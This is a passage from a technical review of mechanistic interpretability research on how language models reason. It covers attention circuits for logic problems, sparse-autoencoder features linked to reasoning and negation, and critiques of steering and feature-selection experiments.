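$$A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

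Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and softmax turns the match scores into positive weights that add up to 1. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes attention as two circuits, one in which queries and keys determine where information comes from and another in which values determine what information moves.

To find the heads that matter, Hong and colleagues changed the question from C to E, so that the proof should begin with D instead of A. They then ran the original prompt, replaced one head's output with its output from the altered prompt, and measured how far the model's preference moved from A towards D. In Gemma-2-9B they identified a circuit of 13 heads in four groups.

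| Group | Where a typical head attends | Preference kept without the group |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | Conclusion of the relevant rule (over 85%) | −97% |
| Rule-moving | The variable in the question (about 50%) | −40% |
| Fact-processing | The relevant fact (about 60%) | 17% |
| Decision | The correct first letter (about 80%) | −111% |

The last column comes from a test of whether the 13 heads are enough. The researchers ran these heads normally and froze all the others at their values from the altered prompt. The model kept 94 percent of its original preference for the right letter, measured as a difference between logits. When the researchers left one group of heads out of the circuit, the model kept little of this preference or switched to the answer for the altered question, which gives the negative values.

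They also checked the rule-locating heads by swapping the order of the two rules. The swap leaves the answer unchanged, but a head that uses keys from the swapped prompt should retrieve the wrong rule. The rule-locating heads had the largest effect in this test. This supports their label well, because the two prompts differ only in where the rules appear.

Most of the circuit's computation happens after the model has read the question. Hong and colleagues found a different arrangement in three-layer transformers trained on the task alone. These small models were almost perfectly accurate, but they mixed processing the facts with writing the proof, so a model can solve the problem without separating the two steps so cleanly.

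### How much of this is applying a rule

The evidence that models find the rule and the facts is stronger than the evidence that they apply the rule. In an "or" problem, a model can choose the right letter by finding a true variable in the rule, without a general representation of "or". If "and" replaces "or" in the same problem, the relevant fact becomes "B is false", so a model that handles both words has to treat the same facts differently depending on the word.

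Gemma-2-27B was the only model in which Hong and colleagues studied both "and" and "or". They found additional heads there that attend to these words, and these heads had a strong effect when the researchers swapped one word for the other. This is closer to evidence of rule-following, but it doesn't show how the model combines the word with the facts.

Changing individual MLPs had little effect in Gemma-2-9B, except in the first layer, even though MLPs seem a likely place for that step. However, the main test could miss some of what MLPs compute. It changes only the question, so an MLP that computes the same thing for both questions would show no effect.

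*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from the Qwen3, Llama and Mistral families on 11 kinds of logical rule. One kind was De Morgan's laws, which make "not (A and B)" equivalent to "not A or not B". A typical prompt was "A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is". To answer it, a model has to evaluate a Boolean expression rather than draw a conclusion from an implication. Researchers also use Boolean evaluation to study error detection.

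For each part of the prompt, the researchers replaced the activations at one layer with an average, which removes the information specific to that part. In all four models, replacing the activations for the facts had the largest effect in early layers, for the expression in middle layers and for the question in late layers. This order stayed the same when the facts came after the expression, so the prompt's layout alone does not explain it.

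The pattern also appeared when Chen and colleagues altered only the MLPs, which suggests that MLPs contribute throughout. The researchers say they don't know whether these MLPs encode the facts, carry out the Boolean operation or combine the results. Transcoders could help to find out.

On harder rules, the late layers depended more on the tokens that state the facts (average correlation about 0.45). All of these results come from pairs of problems where the model solved both versions, so they provide little evidence about why models fail. When the facts came first, these pairs made up about 75 percent of the total for Qwen3 but only 35 to 38 percent for Llama and Mistral.

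### Syllogisms and believable content

A syllogism draws a conclusion from two premises about categories, as in "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are C." In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) gave GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, everything except the final letter and compared its scores for C and B. The test measures whether the model draws the new conclusion or repeats the first premise, which would also be true.

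The circuit starts by favouring B. Early heads find the previous occurrence of "A are" and promote the letter that followed it. Other heads detect that B appears twice, and one head in layer 11 lowers B's score. Later heads bring C to the end of the prompt. When the researchers replaced the outputs of all heads outside the circuit with averages, the model's performance recovered completely. It also recovered when they used numbers in place of letters, or "Each ... is" in place of "All ... are".

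Kim and colleagues describe this suppression of a repeated word as error correction, unlike the way an expert would apply a rule. It could produce invalid conclusions. For example, in "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are", B appears twice in the premises but is the only valid ending. A model that relied on suppression might answer C. The study used only valid forms of syllogism, so its results don't rule out this error.

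Its results on other forms suggest limits. The model reached 60 percent accuracy on four of 15 valid forms, none of which contains a negation, and the circuit was necessary and sufficient for all four. On "All A are B. No C are B. Therefore, no C are A", the model scored 4 percent. Guessing between the two letters would give about 50 percent, so the model almost always favored the repeated letter.

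The results are less clear when the arguments use familiar words. Kim and colleagues compared believable arguments, such as "All men are humans. All humans are mortal. Therefore, all men are mortal", with unbelievable ones, such as "All pilots are people. All people are blond. Therefore, all pilots are blond." Removing the circuit hurt performance on both. Keeping only the circuit was enough for the believable arguments but not for the unbelievable ones.

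Kim and colleagues also replaced the subject, "men" or "pilots" here, which should not affect the choice between the last two terms. When the terms were letters, this left the average logit difference unchanged, but when they were words, it reduced the difference by 0.66, though the effect varied widely between prompts. They conclude that heads carrying world knowledge interfere with the circuit. A feature that fires on valid, believable arguments might therefore reflect familiar content rather than validity, and researchers would need arguments with false premises to distinguish the two.

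### Why single-position features are not enough

All three circuit studies analyse attention heads and raw activations, not sparse features. This matters because inference depends on attention moving information between tokens, while SAEs and transcoders describe one position at a time. In the opening problem, an SAE might find a feature for "the rule about C" at the end of the question, but it could not show how the model selected that rule.

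Attribution graphs, including those in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, hold the attention patterns fixed. A graph of the opening problem could therefore show arrows from "A or B implies C" to the answer, but not why the rule-locating heads selected that rule instead of "D implies E".

Whole heads are not ideal units either. One head may do several unrelated jobs, and several heads may share one job, just as neurons can share features. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, call this attention superposition. Their method, Lorsa, replaces each attention block with thousands of narrow heads, each of which writes along a single direction $w_o$:

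$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,(w_v \cdot x_j), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{h \in \text{top } K} z_i^h\, w_o^h$$

The number $z_i$ is a head's strength at position $i$. It plays the same role as a feature's strength in an SAE, but it can depend on earlier tokens. Training pushes the heads' combined output to match that of the original block. In Llama-3.1-8B, Lorsa uses about 32,000 heads per layer, compared with the model's 32, and keeps the 128 strongest at each position. About a quarter of the learned units were spread over several of the original heads.

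He and colleagues found Lorsa heads that show how the model retrieves numbers for addition, a step that the arithmetic graphs don't explain. On the prompt "36+62=", three heads bring information about the first number to the last position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to last digits from 4 to 6, and the third to last digits from 6 to 8, so 36 is the only number that fits all three.

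A similar result for logic would be valuable, but Lorsa has limitations that matter especially there. In Llama, groups of 128 Lorsa heads share their query and key weights, so each layer has only about 256 independent attention patterns. In early attempts, He and colleagues also failed to find Lorsa heads whose queries or keys depend on other Lorsa heads. The circuit in *A Implies B* relies on such dependencies, since its later heads use what the rule-locating heads retrieve.

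*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains the model further so that its attention uses fewer connections. After this training, accounting for 90 percent of a typical arrow in a GPT-2 attribution graph took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer attention heads. The graphs become easier to read, but they describe the retrained model rather than the original.

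### A feature for "not"

Sparse features provide direct evidence of how models handle negation. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) looked for features that fire more strongly on sentences such as "He is not happy with the price" than on their affirmative versions. They then added or subtracted one feature's direction while the model translated a sentence. In Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, changing a single feature this way added or removed the negation in at least 91 percent of test cases, for source sentences in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. The feature in Llama-3.1-8B was less reliable, especially in Vietnamese.

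A direction computed from the average difference between raw activations worked about as well, so this control didn't require a sparse dictionary. Nguyen and colleagues also tested only translation, and a feature that puts "not" into a sentence may have no role in inference. For example, "If it is raining, the road is wet. The road is not wet" implies that it is not raining. If a researcher removes the negation from the second sentence, nothing follows about the rain, because something else could have wet the road. A model that uses the feature in inference should change its answer to "undetermined". If it answers "it is raining", the edit has only reversed the wording.

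A study of features for "if", "and" or "all" would need similar tests, in which the correct change differs from the one word association would produce. The circuit studies' evidence on these words is about attention heads.

### What models learn from formal logic

Even if a model has a feature for negation, it may lack a general operation that can negate any statement. In *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks*, Langedijk, Jumelet and Zuidema (2025) trained small networks on 800,000 logical formulas. For each formula, the network had to find values for the variables that make the formula true. For "not a, and (b or c)", one solution is to make a false and b true. All the networks solved at least 87 percent of ordinary test formulas.

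The researchers then removed particular combinations from the training data, such as "not" applied to an "or" expression. The networks handled most kinds of unseen combination, but ordinary transformers failed on even the simplest examples when the missing combination was "not" applied to another operator. Langedijk and colleagues conclude that these models had to learn negation separately for each operator. Networks with built-in information about a formula's structure did better in two of three cases. The transformers had about 1.8 million parameters, so large language models may well behave differently, but the experiment shows that a model can score highly without learning a rule that generalises.

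Training on logic can help with other tasks. Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, trained a model with 254 million parameters on formal derivations built from 247 types of inference rule, then on about 100 billion tokens of ordinary text. Between the two stages, they discarded the model's representations of the logical symbols. The model averaged 87.4 percent on 17 language tasks, against 77.3 percent for a model trained only on ordinary text.

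The tasks covered skills such as word formation and reading comprehension, not logical inference. The researchers also kept only tasks on which at least one model with symbolic pretraining reached 80 percent, which may favour those models. The gain suggests that something useful carried over from the derivations, though not necessarily the inference rules.

### Formal proof

Proof assistants such as Lean are programs that check whether each step of a proof written in a formal language is valid, so they could provide unusually clear tests of reasoning features. So far, sparse features have shown more about what theorems state than about how models prove them.

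Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, used SAE features to match problems written in Lean with the same problems in three other proof languages. They averaged each feature's strength over all the tokens in a statement, then gave rare features more weight by multiplying the average by $\log\frac{N}{1+n}$, where $N$ is the number of statements and $n$ is the number on which the feature fires. The scores below are for Gemma-2-9B. A statement contributes 1 if its match ranks first, ½ if second, ⅓ if third, and so on.

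| Target language | Raw activations | Unweighted features | Weighted features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isabelle | 0.912 | 0.882 | 0.961 |
| HOL Light | 0.539 | 0.493 | 0.898 |
| Metamath | 0.210 | 0.095 | 0.661 |

The improvement depends on the weighting, but a random dictionary with the same weighting did worse than raw activations, so the learned features matter too. A model trained specifically for retrieval scored higher still on formal mathematics, at 0.97 to 0.99, although Yang and colleagues suspect that it may have memorised some of the problems. They removed all proofs from the data, and averaging over tokens discards much of the order that separates "A implies B" from "B implies A". The results show that features can identify a theorem's subject, but they provide no evidence about proof steps.

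There seems to be little published work on the internals of theorem-proving models. *Steering LLMs for Formal Theorem Proving* (2025) derives directions in activation space from informal reasoning and adds them to a model's activations as it writes formal proofs. This improved proof search, apparently because it made the output more structured. The method uses whole activation directions, so it doesn't identify features for particular inference rules.

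A study of such features could compare proof states that contain the same symbols. If a model is given "p implies q" and p and has to prove q, it can use modus ponens, the rule that derives q from these two premises. If it is given "p implies q" and q and has to prove p, the corresponding step is invalid. A feature for modus ponens should fire only in the first case, even when p and q stand for unfamiliar statements. Ablating it should block that step but leave other rules intact, and activating it in the second case should make the model attempt a step that Lean rejects. The study would also have to explain how attention selects the two premises from a longer list, because a feature that fires only after this selection may be recording the inference rather than making it.

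## Finding reasoning features by comparing activations

The circuit studies each start from a short prompt and work out how a model chose its next token. That is hard to extend to a solution that runs to thousands of tokens, so many researchers look instead for features that fire differently when a model is reasoning. They mostly follow one recipe. They run a model on reasoning text and on some other text, and give each feature a score, which in its simplest form is the difference between two averages:

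$$s_i = (\text{average of } z_i \text{ on reasoning text}) - (\text{average of } z_i \text{ on other text})$$

Researchers then read passages that activate the top-scoring features, label the features, and steer or ablate them to see whether the model's output changes.

Comparing activations can narrow tens of thousands of features down to a few dozen without tracing a circuit. But the scores are only correlations, so a high score may reflect wording rather than reasoning. *Do k-Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Thinking Patterns?*, an exploratory study of a small DeepSeek model, reports several features that activate strongly on tokens related to reasoning, but these activations could reflect either one.

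### ReasonScore

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, applied this method to DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a distilled reasoning model. They trained an SAE with 65,536 features on the output of layer 19, using a billion tokens, half from ordinary chats and half from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. About 85 features are active on each token, and they account for 84.2 percent of the variance in the activations.

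They hypothesized that certain words mark the moments when the model reasons. To find these words, they compared DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with reference solutions to the same problems and ranked words by how much more often DeepSeek-R1 used them. They removed words that are common in books, then picked ten of the rest, partly by reading the model's solutions. Khamadeev and Galichin (2025), in *Reasoning-related features discovered in large language models*, give "wait", "maybe", "alternatively" and "however" as examples.

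The ReasonScore of feature $i$ is

$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu_i^{\text{near}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\text{near}}}\, H_i^{\alpha} - \frac{\mu_i^{\text{far}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\text{far}}}$$

Here $\mu_i^{\text{near}}$ is the feature's average strength close to one of the ten words, from two tokens before it to three tokens after, and $\mu_i^{\text{far}}$ is its average strength everywhere else. Dividing by the sum over all features turns each average into a share of the total activation. The factor $H_i$ measures how evenly the feature responds to the ten words:

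$$H_i = -\frac{1}{\log 10} \sum_{r=1}^{10} p_i(r) \log p_i(r)$$

where $p_i(r)$ is the proportion of the feature's response that falls near word $r$. $H_i$ is 1 if the feature responds equally to all ten words and 0 if it responds to only one. The exponent $\alpha$, which Galichin and colleagues set to 0.7, controls how much this matters.

Suppose a feature has 0.4 percent of the activation near the ten words and 0.1 percent elsewhere. If it responds evenly to all ten, its score is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 percent. If it responds evenly to only two, $H_i$ is about 0.3, the first term shrinks to 0.17 percent, and the score is 0.07 percent. If it responds only to "wait", the score is −0.1 percent. The formula therefore screens out features that detect a single word, but not a feature that detects the hesitant style all ten words share. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested for this possibility in *Do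 Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* by inserting cue words into other text.

The comparison also takes place within one kind of text. Galichin and colleagues computed the score on 10 million tokens from the reasoning dataset, so "everywhere else" includes the passages in which DeepSeek-R1 squares an expression or substitutes a value. Features that take part in those steps get lower scores as a result. Of the three abilities that "reasoning" covers, ReasonScore can find features related to managing a long solution, but it gives lower scores to features for calculating or applying an inference rule.

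The researchers examined the 200 highest-scoring features by hand. They judged 46 to be good candidates and sorted their behaviour into uncertainty (hesitation and provisional statements), exploration (considering several possibilities) and reflection (going back over earlier steps). The other 154 had patterns too ambiguous to classify. As a further check, they steered each of the 46 at various strengths and had GPT-4o describe the effect on the text. The descriptions of 41 features fitted groups such as "self-correction" and "numerical accuracy", and the other five features went into a mixed group.

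### What steering the features did

To steer a feature, Galichin and colleagues added its direction to the activations while the model wrote, at twice the highest strength they had recorded for it. They first tried all 46 features on MATH500. Nine raised accuracy by at least half a percentage point, 29 had little effect or lowered it by up to two points, and eight lowered it by up to four. This is not far from what chance would produce. If steering had no effect and repeated runs varied with a standard deviation of one point, about 14 of the 46 features would appear to raise accuracy by at least half a point.

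They selected the nine best features for further testing, along with feature 3942, which made solutions shorter. They published full results for seven of these ten. The table gives accuracy in percent, based on a majority vote over four answers. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Steered feature | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | Length on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
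| None | 53.3 | 93.2 | 50.0 | – |
| 3942 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 46.5 | −12.8% |
| 4395 | 56.7 | 95.4 | 52.0 | +5.1% |
| 16441 | 60.0 | 95.0 | 54.0 | +5.1% |
| 16778 | 56.7 | 94.0 | 51.0 | +20.5% |
| 25953 | 60.0 | 94.2 | 53.0 | +7.7% |
| 46691 | 56.7 | 94.2 | 54.0 | +7.7% |
| 61104 | 66.7 | 95.0 | 53.0 | −7.7% |

The paper's abstract reports a gain of 2.2 percent on benchmarks and solutions that are 20.5 percent longer. Both figures are for MATH500, but they come from different features. Feature 4395 produced the accuracy gain and lengthened solutions by only 5.1 percent, while feature 16778 produced the extra length and raised accuracy by 0.8 points. The gains don't simply come from longer solutions, since feature 61104, which the researchers interpret as uncertainty, had the largest effect on AIME and made solutions slightly shorter on all three benchmarks.

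Six of the seven features raised accuracy on all three benchmarks, which is the best evidence in the table. But all of them are compared with the same single unsteered run, so if that run scored low by chance, every feature would look helpful. The benchmarks are also small. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the rise from 53.3 to 66.7 percent is four more correct answers, and the 2.2-point gain on MATH500 is eleven more out of 500. The researchers had also used MATH500 to choose the features, so it is not an independent test. The table does not include a random feature steered just as strongly, which would show how much any disturbance changes the scores.

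The first version of the paper, which Galichin and colleagues posted in March 2025, had different results. Its abstract contained no numbers, but Paper Reviews by AI's *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (2025), a machine-written summary, reproduces the preprint's steering table. The table covers four other features and gives accuracy for single answers instead of majority votes. All four features raised accuracy on AIME, from 46.6 percent to between 50 and 60 percent. On MATH500, three raised it by up to 2.0 points and one lowered it. On GPQA Diamond, three lowered it.

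The unsteered model scored 54.0 percent on GPQA Diamond in the preprint and 50.0 percent in the published paper, even though majority voting usually raises scores. Steering did not raise the score above 54.0 for any feature in the published table, so much of the apparent gain on that benchmark may be variation in the baseline. The steering results show that some of the features change how long the model writes, and they suggest that a few may help it a little. They are too noisy to support the claim in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), a later study of reinforcement learning, that ReasonScore provides "direct evidence" that sparse features can expose reasoning mechanisms.

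### Looking for the features in the base model

Galichin and colleagues also asked whether reasoning training had created the features. They trained an SAE on the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, using ordinary web text. They then continued training the SAE on the reasoning model, on reasoning text, or on both, and checked which of the original features appeared in each new dictionary. A feature counted as present if some direction in the new dictionary had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it (an angle of at most about 46 degrees).

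| Model | Text | Of the top 200 | Of the 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Ordinary | 6% | 0% |
| Reasoning | Ordinary | 9% | 0% |
| Base | Reasoning | 17% | 4% |
| Reasoning | Reasoning (text changed first) | 78% | 60% |
| Reasoning | Reasoning (model changed first) | 73% | 51% |

Galichin and colleagues conclude that the features exist only after reasoning training. This doesn't follow directly, because a feature can be present in the model but missing from the SAE's dictionary. In the second row, none of the 46 features appears even though the model is the reasoning model itself, since the SAE wasn't trained on the text on which they fire.

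The third row is better evidence, since the base model read the same reasoning text and only about two of the 46 features were detected. But the method misses 40 to 49 percent of the features even when the reasoning model reads reasoning text. It would also miss a feature whose direction had rotated by 50 degrees during training, and Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that rotation could hide a match. The base model may well represent hesitation in a different direction. To test this, one could run both models on the same solutions and look for base-model features that activate at the same points, whatever their direction.

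### Choosing the most active features

A simpler way to choose features is by how active they are. Cheng and colleagues, whose suppression of three features in *Thinking vs. NoThinking* damaged the formatting of answers, ranked features by total activation volume, the sum of a feature's strengths over all tokens:

$$\text{TAV}_i = \sum_{n=1}^{N} z_i^{(n)}$$

Researchers compared two modes of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. In Thinking mode, the model writes its chain of thought as usual. In NoThinking mode, the researchers keep the thinking section empty, so the model writes only a final solution. They trained a separate TopK SAE with 65,536 features on layer 13 for each mode, and tested both modes on three sets of competition problems of increasing difficulty.

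In Thinking mode, feature 4416 accounted for 82 percent of the 100 strongest activations on the easiest problems, 96 percent on the middle set and 100 percent on the hardest. In NoThinking mode, the leading feature accounted for 37, 83 and 100 percent. Cheng and colleagues infer that the model uses a stable pathway for thinking regardless of difficulty, but draws on different features as needed when it answers directly.

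Differences in activation strength and test set size could explain much of this. Feature 4416 reaches average strengths of about 74 and the runner-up about 53, so a list of the strongest activations will consist mostly of feature 4416 regardless of what either feature does. The test sets contain 40 easy problems, 60 of middle difficulty and 503 hard ones. If the researchers used all of them, the top 100 for the hard set came from a much larger pool, which favours whichever feature has the highest peaks. The shares would then rise from easy to hard in both modes, as they did.

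Cheng and colleagues describe feature 4416 as a monitor of trial-and-error reasoning. It fires on phrases such as "Wait, let's see", but also during calculations such as "8.97 squared is about 80.4609". They describe the leading NoThinking feature as a formatter, because it fires on the code for mathematical symbols. These descriptions fit the text of the two modes, since chains of thought are conversational and final solutions are full of formulas. On the easy problems, mathematical symbols made up 15.6 percent of the tokens that activated the top 20 features in Thinking mode and 22.3 percent in NoThinking mode. On the middle set, the figures were 14.6 and 14.5 percent, so the contrast between verbal and symbolic work is not stable across the two problem sets.

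Activity is a poor guide to a feature's importance. For example, over a thousand tokens, a feature that fires at strength 50 on every token would have a total activation of 50,000, while one that fires at strength 20 on a single token, when the model abandons a failed approach, would have a total of 20. Yet the first may act as little more than a constant, while the second could determine how the solution continues. A feature's influence also depends on how later layers use its direction, which is why attribution graphs multiply activation strength by a connection weight.

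The suppression experiment doesn't settle the matter. Besides damaging the formatting, it made the output much longer.

| Suppressed feature | Words like "wait", per 1,000 tokens | Boxed answers kept | Output length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28634 | +34 | 0% | +454% |
| 4416 | −19 | 10% | +410% |
| 8893 | −4 | 0% | +107% |

When Cheng and colleagues suppressed feature 28634, the ratio of distinct words to total words also fell by 63 percent. They interpret the extra text as compensation, with the model producing more signs of thinking because it can no longer make progress. But the ratio falls as any text gets longer, because common words recur. If an output grew to 5.5 times its length without adding any new words, the ratio would fall by 82 percent.

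A model stuck repeating "wait" until it reached its length limit would also write more, use more such words and never reach a boxed answer. Cheng and colleagues don't report whether the answers were correct, and they didn't suppress other features for comparison. The three features are among the largest components of the activation, so removing them changes it a lot, and an equally large change in a random direction might do similar damage.

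### Comparing separately trained dictionaries

The two modes are also hard to compare because each has its own SAE. Features are numbered separately in each dictionary, so feature 4416 in one could correspond to any feature in the other, or to none. Feature strengths are hard to compare too. A feature with strength $z_i$ and direction $d_i$ contributes $z_i d_i$ to the activation, and this product stays the same if the strength doubles and the direction's length halves. Unless both SAEs keep their directions at the same length, a typical maximum of 75 in Thinking mode and 60 in NoThinking mode need not reflect any difference in the model.

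Two SAE dictionaries can also divide the same information into features differently. On easy problems, the strongest activations were spread across four features in NoThinking mode and two in Thinking mode. The model may use more components when it answers directly, or one SAE may have learned a single feature for mathematical notation where the other learned several. The second explanation could easily apply here because the researchers used different text, batch sizes and amounts of training for the two SAEs.

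Two separate dictionaries can still show that each mode has features of a certain kind, if the labels are accurate. But a researcher needs a shared dictionary to show that one mode uses a particular feature more than the other. The simplest way to get one is to train a single SAE on both kinds of text. To compare two models, a crosscoder can provide the shared dictionary. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues trained crosscoders jointly on a distilled DeepSeek model and its base. They then chose features by their estimated effect on the word "wait", rather than relying on activity alone.

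### From tokens to steps

Galichin and colleagues widened their comparison from single words to six-token windows because a word alone may miss important context. A reasoning step is longer still. "So the train takes 3 hours" is one step but several tokens, and an ordinary SAE gives each token its own list of features. Each list also has to describe everything in the activation, so it mixes the step's new content with what the model had already established.

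In *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) encode a whole step $s_k$ as one list of features, given the problem and the earlier steps $C_k$:

$$h_k = \text{Encoder}(C_k, s_k), \qquad z_k = \text{ReLU}(W h_k + b), \qquad \hat{s}_k = \text{Decoder}(C_k, z_k)$$

The decoder must reproduce the text of the step from the features and the context, and an L1 penalty limits how much information the features can carry. The features therefore need to encode only what the context doesn't already provide. If the problem mentions 3 boxes of 8 pencils and the step is "3 × 8 = 24", the decoder can get 3 and 8 from the problem, and the features might encode little more than "multiply".

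Unlike the SAEs described so far, this one uses language models as its encoder and decoder. Both start as copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B or Llama-3.2-1B, and they reconstruct text instead of an activation. The features show how a network can summarise a step, which may not be how the model that wrote the step computed it. They are also less sparse. The dictionary has only as many features as $h_k$ has dimensions, and on average 29 percent of them are active in the Qwen version and 16 percent in the Llama version, compared with 0.13 percent in the SAE of Galichin and colleagues.

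Yang and colleagues tested what information the features contain by training small classifiers on them. For comparison, they used a token-level SAE and combined its features over all tokens in the step.

| What the classifier predicts | Simple guess | Token SAE | Step SAE (Qwen) | Step SAE (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a step is correct, GSM8K | 70.5% | 74.4% | 78.6% | 80.6% |
| Whether a step is correct, MATH500 | 70.7% | 86.9% | 82.7% | 86.2% |
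| Whether a step follows logically, MATH500 | 55.1% | 67.4% | 76.6% | 71.9% |
| Length of a step (error in tokens), GSM8K | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

The step-level features predict a step's length far better than the token-level features do, but the decoder needs the length to reproduce the step, so training more or less forces the features to encode it. They predict correctness, which matters more, better on GSM8K but worse on MATH500. Their clearest advantage is in predicting whether a step follows from the context, though GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels for that test.

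The sparse features also beat the dense vector $h_k$ on every measure. The model computes them from $h_k$, so they cannot contain more information than it does, and the gain must come from making the information easier for a small classifier to use. The encoder's input includes the finished step, so the experiment can't support Yang and colleagues' conclusion that language models partly know whether a step is correct before they write it.

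The researchers tested whether the features leave out information from the original context by decoding them in the context of a different problem. Language models then rated how independent the results were of the original context, and the ratings averaged at least 4.9 out of 5. However, the researchers told the raters to give incoherent text a high score too, as long as it didn't repeat the original context. The test supports the claim that little carries over, but it doesn't measure whether the features still express a sensible step.

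Yang and colleagues also put the correctness classifier to practical use. They sampled 16 answers to each problem and weighted each vote by the estimated probability $p$ that it was correct:

$$\text{Score}(a) = \sum_{i:\, a_i = a} p_i^{\tau}$$

With $\tau = 0$, this is an ordinary majority vote. With $\tau = 1$, three votes for the answer 12, each with probability 0.4, score 1.2 and lose to two votes for 15, each with probability 0.9, which score 1.8. Compared with a majority vote, weighting raised accuracy on GSM8K from 46.2 to 46.8 percent for Qwen2.5-0.5B and from 16.6 to 19.4 percent for Llama-3.2-1B. For a much larger DeepSeek model, it raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 86.67 to 90 percent, a difference of one problem, and did not change accuracy on AIME 2025 or MATH500.

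### Encoding chunks of text

Other researchers keep the usual SAE and change only its input. Some use sentences as the unit, mainly to compare models before and after reasoning training. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, average the activations over a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens and encode the average as a single list of features. They motivate this with backtracking, which a single word such as "wait" doesn't reliably identify. For example, a passage about a traveller who finds the road blocked and tries another may not contain the word, and a sign may use it only to ask visitors to wait by the entrance.

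They trained three versions, which differ in what the features must predict. For two neighbouring chunks A and B from the same document, the main terms of the first two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mean}} = \lVert \hat{y}(\mu_A) - \mu_A \rVert^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{cross}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert \hat{y}(\mu_A) - \mu_B \rVert^2 + \lVert \hat{y}(\mu_B) - \mu_A \rVert^2\right)$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the SAE's output. Mean-Chunk rebuilds the chunk's own average. Cross-Chunk predicts the neighbour's average, which favours information that the two passages share, such as their topic, over exact wording. Joint-Chunk does both, using all its features for its own chunk and half of them for the neighbour.

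The researchers trained all three on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, with 65,536 features and a billion tokens of general text, and trained two token-level SAEs on the same data. They then used a language model to judge 1,000 random features from each dictionary. By its ratings, 34.8 percent of Mean-Chunk features represented a stable concept beyond surface wording, compared with 17.2 percent for a standard token-level SAE. Cross-Chunk was best at matching passages from the same document that shared few words, ranking the right passage in the top five 77.0 percent of the time, compared with 64.1 percent for the better token-level SAE.

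Wang and colleagues had a language model write passages that each showed one of five reasoning patterns, such as planning, induction or backtracking. They picked one feature per pattern and set its threshold so that it fired on at most 5 percent of unrelated documents. They then tested the features on passages rewritten to keep the pattern without its telltale words. Mean-Chunk's backtracking feature detected 66 percent of these passages. The features from both token-level SAEs detected under 5 percent, no better than the false alarm rate their thresholds allowed.

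The gap is large, but the test was harder for the token-level SAEs. The rewriting removed the words their features had fired on, but did not target whatever had triggered the chunk-level features. Wang and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that someone searching for reasoning text will often meet passages without such words. That is a fair argument for using chunk-level features in search, but the test is less fair as a comparison of what the two kinds of SAE represent.

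How researchers combine token-level features also affects detection. When Wang and colleagues averaged the features over 128-token chunks and reset the thresholds, the share of the original passages that the standard SAE's backtracking feature detected fell by 31 percentage points. The share it wrongly flagged among passages with the telltale words but no backtracking also fell, by 24 points.

In this test, the model only reads passages about people who change their plans. Even with a perfect score, a feature that recognises such stories may have no role when a model abandons its own failed attempt at an equation. To establish that link, researchers would have to run chunk-level features on a reasoning model's own solutions, then ablate the backtracking feature and check whether the model stops correcting its mistakes or only stops saying that it will.

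## Trying to refute a reasoning feature

Researchers can find candidate reasoning features by comparing activations. Ma, Liang and colleagues treated each candidate as a hypothesis and looked for text that would disprove it. They presented the work, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. In the main experiments, a language model wrote counterexamples for 248 features that had passed a simpler test. None of these features met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature.

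### Why sparsity may favour the cue

Ma and colleagues begin with a mathematical reason why such features might follow wording instead of reasoning. They suppose that an activation on reasoning text has two parts. One is a stable cue, such as the word "wait". The other varies from solution to solution, with the phrasing and the way the writer divides the work into steps:

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

Here $v_1$ is the direction of the cue, and $g$ is random variation with an average squared length of 1, spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions. All $k$ directions are perpendicular to one another. The dictionary contains exactly these directions, so without a sparsity penalty it would rebuild the activation perfectly, and any loss must come from the penalty.

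Because the directions are perpendicular, the L1 penalty acts on each one separately. If the activation's component along direction $i$ is $x_i$, the best strength $z_i$ minimises $(x_i - z_i)^2 + \lambda |z_i|$, which gives

$$z_i = \text{sign}(x_i)\,\max(|x_i| - \lambda/2,\ 0)$$

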